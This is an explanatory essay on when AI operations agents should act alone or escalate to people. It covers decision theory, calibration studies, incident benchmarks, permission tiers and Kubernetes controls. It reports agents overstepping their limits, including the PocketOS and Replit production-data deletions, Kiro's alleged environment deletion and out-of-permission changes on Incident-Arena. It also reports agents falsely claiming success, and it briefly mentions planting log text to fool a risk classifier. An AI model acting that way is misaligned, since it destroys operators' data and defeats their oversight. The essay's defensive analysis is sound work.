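Checking whether the database is dead is useful because the agent will act differently depending on the result. The check does not change the agent's average confidence that the database is dead. That confidence is 0.8 before the check. Afterwards the agent will be certain one way or the other, and because "dead" will come up in 80% of cases, the average is still 0.8. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026), a benchmark of how well agents obtain missing facts from people, also bases the value of a fact on how it affects decisions. It measures that value by the loss that can follow from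 not knowing the fact, and it includes control cases with facts that leave the plan unchanged.

A fixed confidence level is a poor signal for when to ask, because the value of information rises with the stakes. Dong and colleagues had two language models play guessing games in which naming the right animal was worth one point and making the right medical diagnosis was worth ten. With a fixed level, a model stops asking at the same confidence in both games, even though the diagnosis matters more. Across these games, flight recommendations and online shopping, their method equalled or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 combinations of task and penalty for asking. None of the tasks involved a live system, and the language models had to estimate the probabilities themselves.

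Real checks are seldom conclusive. Suppose the check always recognises a dead database but wrongly reports a live one as dead one time in ten. The expected disruption from checking first rises from 5.8 to 34.6 minutes, still far below 288.8. After a report of "dead", the probability that the database is dead is about 97.6%. That is below 99.7%, so a second check of the same quality would be worth another five minutes, but only if its errors are independent of the first check's. If a faulty network link caused the first false report, repeating the test over that link will probably produce another.

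*Before Agents Decide* (Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan, 2026) distinguishes three ways of improving the evidence before a decision: acquiring what is missing, transforming what is already there, and probing a system to see how it responds. For the database, the agent could fetch the network logs, line up the times at which different machines lost contact, or send the database a test request. Only the test request adds load to the database, and the operator should take that into account when deciding whether the check is worthwhile.

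Waiting can itself be a check, as a one-minute delay before promotion would have been at GitHub. Using the figures in the database example, the delay adds one minute to every real failure and avoids 1,440 minutes of disruption whenever a break ends within that minute. It would reduce disruption overall if more than one promotion in 1,440 came from a break that short.

An agent can also ask a person too early, when a little more evidence might have made the question unnecessary. Shaikh simulated this with an agent that produces its answer in 40 steps and gets a new hint at each step about whether it will succeed. The agent was right 60% of the time and its helper 90%. One rule compared only handing over now with finishing alone, and ignored what the agent might learn on the way. It handed over 62% of cases at the first step and 68% in all, and 93.4% of the final answers were correct. A rule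 that took the coming hints into account handed over 40%, got 96.0% right and also cost less. Shaikh warns that the simulation satisfies the theory's assumptions by design, and that the results beat the helper's own 90% only because the simulation assumes the helper does equally well on easy and hard cases.

The advantage of looking first disappears if looking is slow or expensive. In Shaikh's model, when one more step costs more than handing over (including the cost of the helper's likely mistakes), the agent should hand over immediately. In operations, an engineer who is already at the screen may answer in one minute, while a thorough check of a large database may take an hour. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) likewise treats uncertainty and the cost of exploring as a joint problem, and finds that agents need well-calibrated starting probabilities to solve it. (A calibrated probability of 80%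 belongs to things that turn out true 80% of the time.)

### When nobody knows the odds

These calculations need an estimate of the probability that the action is right, and sometimes nobody has one. GitHub wrote after its outage that it had not previously seen an internal network break of that size, so it had no past cases for estimating how often such a break ends within a minute.

Gilboa and Schmeidler proposed a way to choose in this situation in 1989. Instead of one probability for each outcome, the decision-maker has a set of probability distributions that are all plausible, written $C$. Each option $f$ gets the lowest expected utility that it has under any distribution in the set, where $u$ measures how good an outcome is:

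$$J(f) = \min_{P \in C} \int u(f)\, dP$$

The decision-maker then picks the option with the highest such minimum. Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that anyone whose preferences meet a list of conditions chooses in this way. The most distinctive condition is an aversion to uncertainty. Ellsberg's urn, which holds an unknown mixture of red and black balls, can illustrate it. Someone may be indifferent between betting on red and betting on black, yet prefer to let a fair coin pick the colour, which makes the chance of winning exactly one half whatever the mixture.

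For an agent deciding whether to ask, the rule is simple. The expected cost of acting is highest when the chance of being right is lowest, and the cost of asking doesn't depend on that chance. If $p_{\text{low}}$ is the lowest plausible value, the agent should act only if

$$p_{\text{low}} \ge 1 - \frac{c_\ell}{c_w}$$

For example, if a redesign has cast doubt on the old records of memory alerts, the engineers may put the probability that a restart is right between 60% and 95%. Their best guess of 85% is above a threshold of 75%, but the lowest value of 60% is below it, so the agent asks a person. If the reviewer is slow or fallible, the operator can use the same lowest value in the extended formula, because the mistakes the reviewer misses are also most frequent at that value.

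Records can supply the lowest value, but a high threshold requires many of them. Suppose an agent has made 200 repairs of one kind without a mistake. At the usual 95% confidence level, this supports a success rate of at least 98.5%. In the payment example with a perfect reviewer and a 15-minute wait, the agent needed 99.1% to act alone, so 200 repairs are not enough. It would need about 330 without a mistake, all of the same kind and on a system that had not changed in any relevant way.

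The harm from a mistake can be as hard to estimate as the chance of making one. During the 2018 outage, GitHub estimated in a status page update recorded at 06:51 UTC that recovery would take two hours. The East Coast databases resumed their primary role at 11:12, and their copies were not fully up to date until 16:24. GitHub had assumed that the copies would catch up at a steady rate, but progress slowed as users in Europe and America began their working day. About 200,000 automatic notifications to other companies' software also expired and were lost, a harm not measured by the length of the outage. A cautious operator would therefore use the highest plausible estimate of the harm from a mistake and the lowest plausible chance of being right.

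This much caution can keep the agent from acting at all. When a fault is new, the agent can't easily rule out that its chance of being right is very low, and it will then never clear the threshold. Yet new faults are where an agent has the most to offer over a script. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also note that an agent that always escalates never reduces the workload it was meant to take over.

The rule stops the agent only from executing. The agent can keep investigating while it waits, and much of its benefit comes from investigating, as it did at the restaurant-software company Zenchef. Each useful check also narrows the range of plausible values.

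The objection is stronger when waiting is itself dangerous, but then the mistake is usually to apply the rule to only one of the options. Suppose a failure may spread to other servers during a 15-minute wait, causing $100,000 of damage. The probability of this is unknown, but plausibly between 1% and 30%. The agent's proposed fix has a 50% to 95% chance of being right, and a wrong fix would cost $20,000. At worst, acting has an expected cost of $10,000, while waiting has one of $30,000, excluding the reviewer's pay. Under Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule the agent should therefore act, even though its fix may have only a 50% chance of being right.

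Someone still has to decide what counts as plausible. In Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem, the set of distributions follows from the decision-maker's own preferences, so an operator can't use it to determine whether 0.6 or 0.3 is the lowest reasonable value. A range that starts at zero blocks every risky action, and a range of a single point brings back the original rule. The operator can at least set the range before an incident, using whatever records exist for that kind of action. An overconfident agent that sets the range during the incident will choose a narrow one and give itself permission to act.

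## Whether AI systems recognise when they are uncertain

All the thresholds in the last section depend on the probability that the agent's action is right. According to the third premise, operators cannot rely on the agent's estimate of that probability. The agent may miss an ambiguity, or it may have good reason for doubt and act anyway.

The estimate should at least be calibrated, in the sense given in the last section. If $\hat{p}$ is the agent's estimate, this means

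$$P(\text{right} \mid \hat{p} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p$$

Confidence estimates need to be calibrated, but they also need to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. An agent that judges three-quarters of its memory alerts correctly could report 75% confidence every time and be perfectly calibrated, but an engineer couldn't use those estimates to decide which alerts to check.

### Eight models with the option to ask

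DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight language models on records of human decisions, such as whether a lender approved a loan, whether a hotel guest cancelled a booking and which of two films a viewer rated higher. Each model first predicted the outcome, then received its own prediction and chose whether to implement it or escalate. Most cases included the accuracy of a simple rule, for example that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 had been approved.

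The researchers varied the stated accuracy to estimate the level at which each model escalated half the time, which they call its implicit threshold. It was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for GPT-5-nano, a smaller model from the same family. For two other models it was above 100%, meaning that on the fitted line they would escalate more than half of all cases even when certain to be right. Neither size nor design predicted the threshold. An operator who replaces one model with another may therefore change how often the agent asks for help, even if its instructions stay the same.

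The researchers then left out the stated accuracy and inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from how often it escalated. These estimates were too high in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition. GPT-5-mini's estimates averaged 80%, close to its real accuracy of 78%, but individual estimates ranged from 38 points too low, on loans, to 27 points too high, on toxic comments. This method makes a model look underconfident if it escalates for reasons other than doubt.

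Two of the models also took a test in which the penalty for a wrong answer was four times the penalty for asking, so a model should have asked whenever its chance of being right was below 75%. The table shows how often each model made the choice with the lower penalty.

| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Stated accuracy only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated as well | 63.9% | 75.8% |
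| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

More reasoning alone did nothing for Qwen because its predictions improved but it also escalated less.

Further training worked much better. After training on worked examples that applied the break-even rule to the stated accuracy, Qwen chose correctly in 98.3% to 100% of cases, even on film ratings, which had not been part of its training.

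Without the stated accuracy, the model's score fell to about 84%. It still did the arithmetic correctly, but it made up an accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%. The 84% score overstates the model's ability, because any accuracy in that range leads to the same choice when a mistake costs 50 times as much as asking. When a mistake costs only four times as much, the exact figure matters, and the model was right only 48% to 68% of the time.

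Qwen had learned the rule for when to ask, but not how to estimate its own chance of being right. In a live incident, an operator can give the agent a figure like 91% only if they have kept suitable records. The experiment also differs from production operations because each case was a single yes-or-no prediction and the models had no tools for collecting evidence. The models are also older than the best ones available in late 2026.

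### Confidence over a long investigation

An investigation can take dozens of steps, and the repair usually comes near the end. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) followed four models over tasks of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the number of steps taken. Combining the results from all steps also hid overconfidence that appeared only late in the tasks. An operator who checks calibration on the combined figures could therefore miss overconfidence when the agent begins the repair.

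Good estimates for each step don't by themselves give a good estimate for the whole task. Suppose an agent has an 80% chance of finding the faulty service and an 80% chance of identifying the cause. It gets both right 80% of the time if its errors in the two steps always occur together, 64% if they are independent, and 60% if they never occur together. Lin and colleagues found that errors within a task affect one another, so multiplying the figures for the individual steps gives the wrong answer.

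People may also struggle to use an AI system's confidence values. Engineers at the company Westermo tried agents that explain why nightly software tests fail. *Supporting Industrial Test-Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Systems* (2026) reports that the engineers found the agents' confidence values difficult to interpret. They valued relevant log lines even when they rejected the proposed cause.

### Wrong diagnoses and harmful repairs

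Researchers test operations agents by deliberately breaking a copy of a system and asking the agent to fix it, as in the well-known benchmarks AIOpsLab and ITBench. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) reports that AIOpsLab accepts a repair if every service is running afterwards, and ITBench accepts it if the alert clears. Restarting prod-api in Microsoft's example would probably pass both tests, regardless of what had filled the memory.

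Fu and colleagues' own benchmark is stricter. It tests agents on 20 faults in three realistic applications, with an hour to repair each. After the agent reports it has finished, the benchmark keeps traffic running, restarts the affected service or triggers the fault again, and checks that the agent changed nothing outside its permissions. Over 3,000 runs with ten models, GPT-6 Astra passed 59% of the time and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 54%.

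Agents often reported success too early. On faults with more than one cause, agents made only part of the necessary repair in 595 runs. They declared the work complete in 549 of these, and only 15 of the 595 passed. In 756 failed runs, the agent reported a fix while the service was still outside its normal limits, and in 448 it changed a setting that the task did not permit it to change. These groups overlap. Agents carried out every action in the reference solution in 1,638 runs, but 672 of these still failed. In about half of those failures, the agent stopped before the system recovered. In most of the rest, it broke a safety limit, for example by correcting the number of database connections and then raising it too far.

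The pass rate of eight models rose from 39.2% at the lowest reasoning setting to 43.8% at the highest, an increase too small to distinguish from chance, while the cost of a run more than doubled.

Incident-Arena provides strong evidence that agents misjudge when they have finished, but weaker evidence about whether they would ask for help, because it gives no credit for escalating. An agent that stopped and called an engineer would fail just like one that damaged the database.

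An agent can also fix a fault that it has misunderstood. In *SREGym* (2026), another benchmark with live systems, repairs worked in 68% to 89% of cases after a correct diagnosis and in 22% to 62% after a wrong one, depending on the agent. A successful repair is therefore poor evidence that the diagnosis was right. Conversely, in the R2Act benchmark, cited by Fu and colleagues, 39.5% to 62.0% of correctly diagnosed incidents received an invalid remedy. In the 5,000 diagnostic runs analysed in *Beyond Fault Localization* (2026), agents that located the fault correctly often had an incomplete account of how it had spread.

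Evidence is more ambiguous when several faults are active at once. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) injected about 60 faults over an hour, so roughly six were active at any time. Depending on the application, between 39% and 76% of alerts could have come from more than one active fault. No agent repaired more than 2.4% of the faults in time. Four of the agents, running on Kimi K2.5, left users with 24% to 50% more degraded service than if nobody had intervened. The same four agents reduced degradation when running on GPT-5.6 Luna. Neither model is among the strongest, and few operators see 60 faults in an hour, so the results apply more to overload than to ordinary operations.

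An agent may diagnose a fault that doesn't exist. The software company Causely asked OpenAI's Codex for the cause of an incident that had not happened. According to *Causely* (2026), Codex found connection errors in a log and blamed a restart 74 minutes earlier. Causely sells a product meant to prevent this, so it had a reason to choose a case that Codex would get wrong.

Vague instructions also lead agents to guess. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, gave coding agents 69 routine operations tasks, each worded in 32 ways that differed in how clearly they stated the action and its target. When the agents acted, they changed the wrong thing or did more than necessary in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs. They were almost as willing to act when the wording placed the task on a shared or production system, where a mistake would spread. The agents ran without approval prompts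 but could still ask for clarification, which the benchmark counted separately.

### Detecting ambiguity from outside the model

A rule that bars an agent from acting when it is uncertain needs a trigger that does not depend on the agent recognising its own uncertainty. One option is to compare answers from several models. Somarouthu (2026), in *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents*, describes how the team behind Kiro, AWS's coding tool, uses an agent to investigate faults in its own service. It sends ambiguous questions to models from three providers and treats disagreement as a reason to gather more evidence. But something still has to classify a question as ambiguous before it goes to the three models.

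Agreement can also be misleading. Three models that read the same healthy heartbeat will probably all conclude that the server is fine, even if it is not. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026), on faults in heavy-vehicle software, finds that agreement between agents helps rank explanations but can push the correct one down the list when only one agent has found it. A system that escalates only when there is no majority would miss such a case, so a well-supported minority answer should count as a warning.

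In repeated sampling, an operator asks one model for the same diagnosis many times, say 20, and counts the answers. If 11 answers are "leak" and nine are "surge", the evidence probably fits both. If all 20 are "leak", the diagnosis may be right, or the model may have retrieved a misleading note about an old leak and repeated the mistake each time.

*Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) turns these counts into a list of answers with a statistical guarantee, called a calibrated prediction set. For each past incident with a known cause, the operator ranks the agent's answers by frequency and notes where the true cause comes. Suppose it was among the top two in at least 90 of 99 past incidents. For a new incident $x$ with true cause $y$, the set $S_2(x)$ of the two most frequent answers then satisfies

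$$P\big(y \in S_2(x)\big) \ge 0.9$$

If all the samples agree, the set has only one member. If it contains both a leak and a surge, it estimates $H(s)$, the set of explanations still plausible after a signal. A program can then check whether any available action suits every explanation, and escalate if none does.

The guarantee holds only if new incidents are interchangeable with past ones, and a redesign of the service can break that condition. It also holds only on average across all incidents. The set may omit the true cause in up to one case in ten, and most of those cases could be rare and expensive faults.

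A program can also check the evidence directly. Xia and colleagues give the example of a company policy assistant that searches again if the passages it found don't cover the question, before the model writes an answer. For a memory alert, a similar check could require that the memory reading and the request count have both arrived and are recent, and that the heartbeat is consistent with the errors users are getting. A limit on the age of evidence might have stopped Codex from blaming a restart 74 minutes earlier. These checks work even when the model's confidence is high, but an engineer has to know in advance which evidence matters for each action.

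An agent's behaviour can also be a sign that its diagnosis is wrong. In SREGym, an agent called Stratus, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged 3.82 repair attempts after a wrong diagnosis and 1.88 after a correct one. A program that stopped the agent after two failed attempts would catch some wrong diagnoses, but by then the agent would have changed the live system twice.

### Setting a threshold from a budget

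If people can review only so many cases, an operator may prefer to decide how many the agent should escalate, then set the escalation threshold to match. *LEASH* (Wang, Oh and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that operate a computer through its screen. A small, cheap model starts each task and hands it to a stronger model, Claude Opus 5, when the task appears to be going wrong. The same method for setting the threshold would work if the task went to a human reviewer instead.

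The method uses the small model's hidden state, the list of numbers that the model computes internally as it produces an action. Wang and colleagues first collect hidden states from past successes and failures. They then measure how far a new state $h$ lies from each group and calculate

$$u(h) = d^2_{\text{pass}}(h) - d^2_{\text{fail}}(h)$$

A high score means that the state looks more like the failures. One check takes place before the task starts and another after every action. If the first should escalate a share $p_q$ of tasks and the second a share $p_a$ of those that remain, the total is

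$$p_{\text{esc}} = p_q + (1 - p_q)\,p_a$$

If 20% of tasks are escalated at the start, the second check must escalate 37.5% of the rest to bring the total to half. Wang and colleagues set each threshold at the score that would have escalated the desired share of the past tasks, so the share of new tasks escalated is only approximately the same.

With the small model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, LEASH handed over 64.1% of tasks and completed 73.7%. Handing over about the same share at random completed 61.7%, so the score helps. More than a quarter of the tasks still failed, partly because Opus 5 fails about as often when it does every task itself. The check during a task was also fairly weak. Wang and colleagues measured it on two models. A step from a failed part of a task scored higher than one from a successful part 57.5% of the time for one model and 60.9% for the other, compared with 50% for guessing.

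A review budget limits how many actions engineers check, but it doesn't limit how many mistakes go through. Suppose an agent proposes 200 actions a day and engineers can review 20. If ten of the actions are wrong, a score that ranks actions perfectly would put all ten among those reviewed. If a faulty release makes 60 of them wrong, at least 40 will go ahead unreviewed, however good the score is. The operator could fix the score threshold instead of the budget, but engineers might then receive more requests than they can review. To limit mistakes, the operator would need to estimate how often the actions the agent doesn't escalate are wrong.

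### Whether newer models overcome the problem

Newer models are better at repairs. On Incident-Arena, Claude Opus 5 passed 36% of runs, while Opus 5.5 passed 54% at a lower price. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 37%, and the more expensive GPT-6 Astra passed 59%. In experiments by DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, a small model learned the escalation rule almost perfectly once it had an accuracy figure to use, which suggests that part of the problem is easy to solve.

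Some agents already leave a question open when they should. In one of Somarouthu's examples, an alarm went off early on a Sunday morning because answers from an AI model were stalling. Within 14 minutes, the agent had narrowed the causes down to a software bug or a change in capacity, and it left the decision to the engineer. Changes to the system around the model can also help. In *Beyond Fault Localization*, a prototype that guards against common diagnostic errors raised accuracy by 3.5 to 35.1 percentage points. The pattern of errors depended more on the software around the model than on the model itself.

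If these improvements continue, the third premise could become false for many ordinary faults. But an agent can be right more often without getting better at recognising when it is wrong. An agent that is right 99% of the time may be just as confident in the remaining 1%, and those are the cases that matter when a mistake does serious damage. Better agents also make fewer mistakes, so the operator has fewer cases in which to check whether an agent's confidence drops when it should.

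A model that repairs more faults isn't always better at keeping to its permissions. In the tests by Fu and colleagues, Claude Fable 5.1 passed more runs than GPT-5.6 Sol (44% against 37%). But Claude Fable 5.1 changed something it should not have in a quarter to a third of its failed runs, compared with about a tenth for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a different fault from failing to notice ambiguity, but it also makes escalation unreliable, because an agent that goes beyond its authority may not follow an instruction to escalate, however well it judges the evidence.

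A fair test of whether agents recognise their own uncertainty would mix clear incidents, ambiguous ones and false alarms, and credit agents for escalating only when the evidence called for it. Existing benchmarks cover parts of this. According to Fu and colleagues, ORCA-bench includes 195 cases with no fault, and the weakest model tested on it invented an implausible cause in 40% of its reports. Bilal and colleagues propose scoring agents on calibration and human intervention as well as on diagnosis. An operator would have to run such a test on its own kinds of faults and repeat it whenever the model changes, since two models from the same family can have thresholds 38 points apart. Until then, the operator has no good reason to let the agent decide when a risky action needs review.

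## Which actions to forbid, gate or leave automatic

An operator who can't rely on the agent to notice doubtful cases can decide in advance, for each kind of action, whether the agent may take it without asking, must ask first or may never take it. The decision depends on whether anyone can undo the action, how much it could affect if it goes wrong (its blast radius), and how much harm each minute of waiting would do. An engineer can estimate all three without knowing what will cause the next fault.

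An online shop might sort some common actions like this:

| Action | If it was a mistake | Blast radius | Cost of waiting | Rule for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count incoming requests | Nothing to undo | A little extra load | High if a repair depends on it | Automatic |
| Add one web server | Remove it again | The hosting bill | High during a surge | Automatic, up to a limit |
| Restart one of twenty web servers | It is back in a minute, without its memory contents | One server | Moderate | Automatic, after saving a copy of the memory |
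| Restart the only payment server | The same, and payments fail meanwhile | Every sale | High | Ask first |
| Delete storage that looks unused | Restore a backup, if one exists | All the data on it | Almost none | Forbidden |

The shop could also put an approval gate on the deletion, but a gate lets through whatever the reviewer misses. Suppose the data are worth $1 million, the agent picks the wrong storage in 1% of its requests, and the reviewer misses half of those. Each request then costs the shop $5,000 on average and saves an engineer perhaps 15 minutes. If the agent is forbidden to delete storage, an engineer has to do it and may also get it wrong. But the engineer first has to find out who uses the storage, while a reviewer can click Approve without checking.

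A command's blast radius is often larger than it looks. In March 2026, Amazon disputed press reports about faults in its online shop. It said that only one of the incidents had involved AI tools, and that in that incident its systems had allowed a team's mistake to have a broader impact than it should have. Limiting the blast radius can make approval unnecessary. An agent that can restart only one of twenty servers at a time, and must wait until that server is healthy before restarting another, can do little damage before someone notices.

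### Whether the undo works

Even an action that can be undone costs something when it is wrong. After a mistaken deletion, the service is down until someone notices and restores the data, and everything added since the last usable copy is lost. In symbols, the cost of the mistake is

$$c_w = d\,(t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{restore}}) + L(a)$$

where $d$ is the loss per minute, $a$ is the age of the latest usable copy and $L(a)$ is the value of the data added since then. A deletion can be a nuisance if the copy is five minutes old and a disaster if it is three months old, although in both cases the operator can truthfully say that a backup exists. To find out which, an engineer has to restore the backup on a separate system, time it, and look at the date of the newest record.

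Restarting a service erases the evidence in the program's memory, so a restart can't be fully undone even though the service comes back by itself. If the agent doesn't save a copy of the memory first, the next memory alert will be just as ambiguous as the last.

Rollbacks have a similar problem. An engineer can restore the previous version of a program, but it may be unable to read orders that the newer version stored in a different format. Restoring the old version also won't recall emails that the newer one already sent to customers.

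### The PocketOS deletion

An AI agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software handles reservations, payments and vehicle tracking for car-rental firms. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* gives the date as 24 April 2026. The company's founder, Jer Crane, described the deletion in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. This is one party's account, written a little over 30 hours after the deletion, when Crane blamed two suppliers and had already contacted lawyers.

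According to Crane, the agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the service used for testing, it encountered a credential that didn't match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage, at PocketOS's hosting provider, Railway, though nobody had asked it to delete anything.

To do this, the agent needed an access token, which works like a password for programs, and it found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web addresses, but it also gave permission to delete storage. The agent sent a single command, and Railway's system deleted the production database in nine seconds without requiring confirmation.

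When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether other environments shared the volume. That explanation is weak evidence of why the agent acted, since a language model composes it afterwards. But a read-only query about which services used the volume would probably have revealed the danger.

The backups that Crane relied on were stored in the same volume and disappeared with it. PocketOS restored his next most recent copy, which was three months old, and on Saturday morning rental firms could not find bookings for customers at the counter. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their records from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

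PocketOS got its data back. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) quotes a 27 April post in which Crane said Railway had recovered the data. Railway's Abdelwahab confirms in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the customer has all of it. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, both said the restoration itself took 30 minutes once Cooper became involved. Techzine wrote that recent data could not be fully recovered, which fits Crane's first post but not his later ones.

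Railway keeps extra copies at another site in case of a disaster, and Abdelwahab explains that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable. The deletion could be undone all along, but Crane didn't know that, and by his account Railway could not tell him for more than 30 hours. His post about it had been viewed more than 6.8 million times, which may have helped him. Other customers can't count on the same help. In persone950's support thread *Database Recovery*, a customer had deleted a production database by mistake, and Railway automatically replied that it does not recover data lost through users' own actions.

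Whether a deletion could be cancelled also depended on how someone made it. A volume deleted in Railway's web dashboard could be recovered for 48 hours, but the API the agent used deleted volumes immediately. An engineer who had tested the undo button in the dashboard would have wrongly concluded that the agent's deletions were reversible too. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the API.

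### An instruction and a hard bar

PocketOS had given the agent written safety rules. One, as the agent quoted it, prohibited destructive commands in git, the program that tracks versions of code, unless the user asked for them. Read literally, the rule doesn't cover storage.

A broader rule might not have helped. In July 2025, an agent made by the software company Replit deleted data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to posts by its user, Lemkin, reported in Fortune (2025). The agent did this during a freeze on changes to production, despite explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval.

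To a language model, an instruction is more text to take into account, along with the task, the error messages and whatever else it has read. A good instruction makes a forbidden action less likely. If the agent still attempts one with probability $\varepsilon$ in each task, and tasks are independent, the chance of at least one attempt in $n$ tasks is

$$1 - (1 - \varepsilon)^n$$

If an agent attempts a forbidden action in an average of one in 10,000 tasks and handles 20,000 tasks a year, the chance of at least one attempt in a year is about 86%. A hard bar makes the attempt fail because software outside the model refuses to carry out the command, but it doesn't change how often the agent tries.

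Crane calls system prompts "advisory, not enforcing" and wants enforcement built into the services that receive commands. A token that could only change web addresses would have prevented the deletion, but Crane says Railway offered no such token. Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed, although he describes them as limited to a workspace or project rather than to one kind of operation, and admits that Railway didn't make the choice obvious. With a 48-hour delay, the command would still have been accepted, but it would have done no harm if someone had noticed in time.

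### The AWS outage and its two explanations

Permissions were also central to an AWS outage in December 2025. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises a Financial Times report from the following February, which cited four people familiar with the matter. AWS engineers had let the company's coding agent, Kiro, make certain changes. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and a customer-facing system was interrupted for 13 hours.

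The newspaper also reported that AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineers using them, and that the engineers did not need a second person's approval, which such changes normally require. A senior employee said there had been at least two outages, which were small but "entirely foreseeable". The other incident involved Amazon Q Developer, another of the company's AI tools.

Amazon rejects this account. It attributes the interruption to user error in configuring access controls, and says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. The interruption affected only AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend on AWS, and only in one of 39 regions. No customer contacted Amazon about it. Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS entirely false. It also told the Financial Times that the engineer had broader permissions than expected,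 and that Kiro requests authorisation by default. It said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools.

TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* notes that Amazon's statement neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted the environment. The newspaper relied on unnamed employees, and Amazon has a product to defend, so outsiders cannot determine what Kiro did. But both sides agree that the engineer's access was too broad. Amazon later made peer review mandatory for production access, which suggests it had not been before.

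Amazon argues that any tool could have caused the outage. That is a good reason to restrict the permission for people and software alike, but the AI tool may still have made a difference. An engineer may have permission to delete a live environment for years without using it, because deletion never seems like a sensible repair, while an agent with the same permission may try it.

If the newspaper is right, the action was only partly reversible, because the plan included rebuilding the environment but customers still lost the service for 13 hours. Waiting to ask a colleague first would probably have done little harm, because few customers need to see their cloud spending within the hour.

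### Action tiers for Kubernetes

Kubernetes is a widely used system for running programs across many machines. Podala Narasimha (2026), in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, proposes a set of controls for agents that work on it. The paper, published in October, is a design by a single author and reports no measurements. It sorts actions into four tiers and gives each a rule for the development, staging and production environments:

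| Tier | Development | Staging | Production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe: read data | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic |
| Propose: draft or simulate a change | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic, but a person reviews and merges the draft |
| Act: change something | Automatic | Notify a person | Ask for approval |
| Destroy: delete something | Ask for approval | Ask for approval | Refused |

Podala Narasimha wants most repairs to go through the "propose" tier. The agent drafts a change, an engineer merges it, and a separate program applies it and keeps the history needed to reverse it. Directly restarting a production service belongs to the "act" tier, so the agent would have to ask first.

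An agent cannot get a person's approval to delete something in production. The Kubernetes API server, which handles changes to the system, refuses any deletion request from an agent's account. Engineers can still delete things from their own accounts.

A rule based only on a command's name would be easy to get around by accident. In Kubernetes, the same command that raises the number of running copies of a program from four to six, adding capacity, can also set it to zero, which takes the service down. The paper's sample policy therefore stops agents from setting the number of copies to zero. Reducing fifty copies to one could be almost as harmful during a busy hour, but the server would allow it, so the decision is left to whoever approves the change.

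These controls would have helped PocketOS only if it had used several together. The sample policy recognises agents by their accounts, but the agent at PocketOS used a token created for something else. Podala Narasimha deals with this by keeping passwords and tokens where the agent can't read them. In this design, the agent also has no direct network connection to the server, so its requests have to pass through a program that checks them.

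The sample policy also covers only two kinds of object, both of which run programs, and leaves out storage volumes. Podala Narasimha presents it as an illustration and makes agents' permissions read-only by default, which would close this gap, but not for an operator who copied only the sample policy. Listing what an agent may do and refusing everything else is safer, because a forgotten entry then causes an inconvenience rather than a deletion.

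Some actions are harmless once but damaging when repeated. In one of the paper's examples, an agent keeps restarting a program whose errors come from a database it depends on, and each restart makes the incident worse. The paper proposes a circuit breaker, which stops the agent and hands the incident to a person. It takes effect after repeated failed repairs of the same object, after repeated refusals by the policy, or when a change doesn't improve the measurement that caused the alert.

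The cut-off works even if the agent doesn't recognise that it is wrong, because another program can count the attempts. Podala Narasimha gives no number, but a limit of two or three would be a reasonable start, given how many more repairs the agent in the SREGym benchmark tried after a wrong diagnosis. The cut-off would not catch a restart that clears a memory alert every night, unless it counted attempts over several weeks. It also would not have saved the PocketOS database, because the first command did all the damage.

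### Who assigns an action to its tier

Tiers work only if something sorts each request correctly. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* warns against relying on a language model for this sorting if it has been exposed to the same untrusted material as the request. An attacker could plant text in a log that makes a deletion look routine to both the agent and the model sorting its requests.

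AWS recommends using fixed rules to decide which actions need approval. The rules should take into account the kind of action, its target and circumstances such as the time of day, how often similar requests arrive and whether anything unusual has happened recently. A language model's assessment can be one input, but the fixed rules determine the outcome. As a baseline, read-only actions need no approval, low-risk changes need one reviewer, and riskier operations such as deletions and payments need stricter approval.

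The advice makes sense even without an attacker, because a second model that reads the same misleading file names may make the same mistake as the first.

A fixed rule works only if the labels it relies on are correct. Fortune (2026) reports that the engineer Alexey Grigorev was updating a website with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, when it destroyed the live site, including a database with years of course data. A setup mistake on a new laptop had caused the automation to misidentify what was real and what was safe to delete. Grigorev recovered the data with help from AWS support. A rule against deletions in production would also have failed if it had relied on the laptop to identify the production system. The production label has to be attached to the system itself, where the agent can't change it.

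### When waiting is worse

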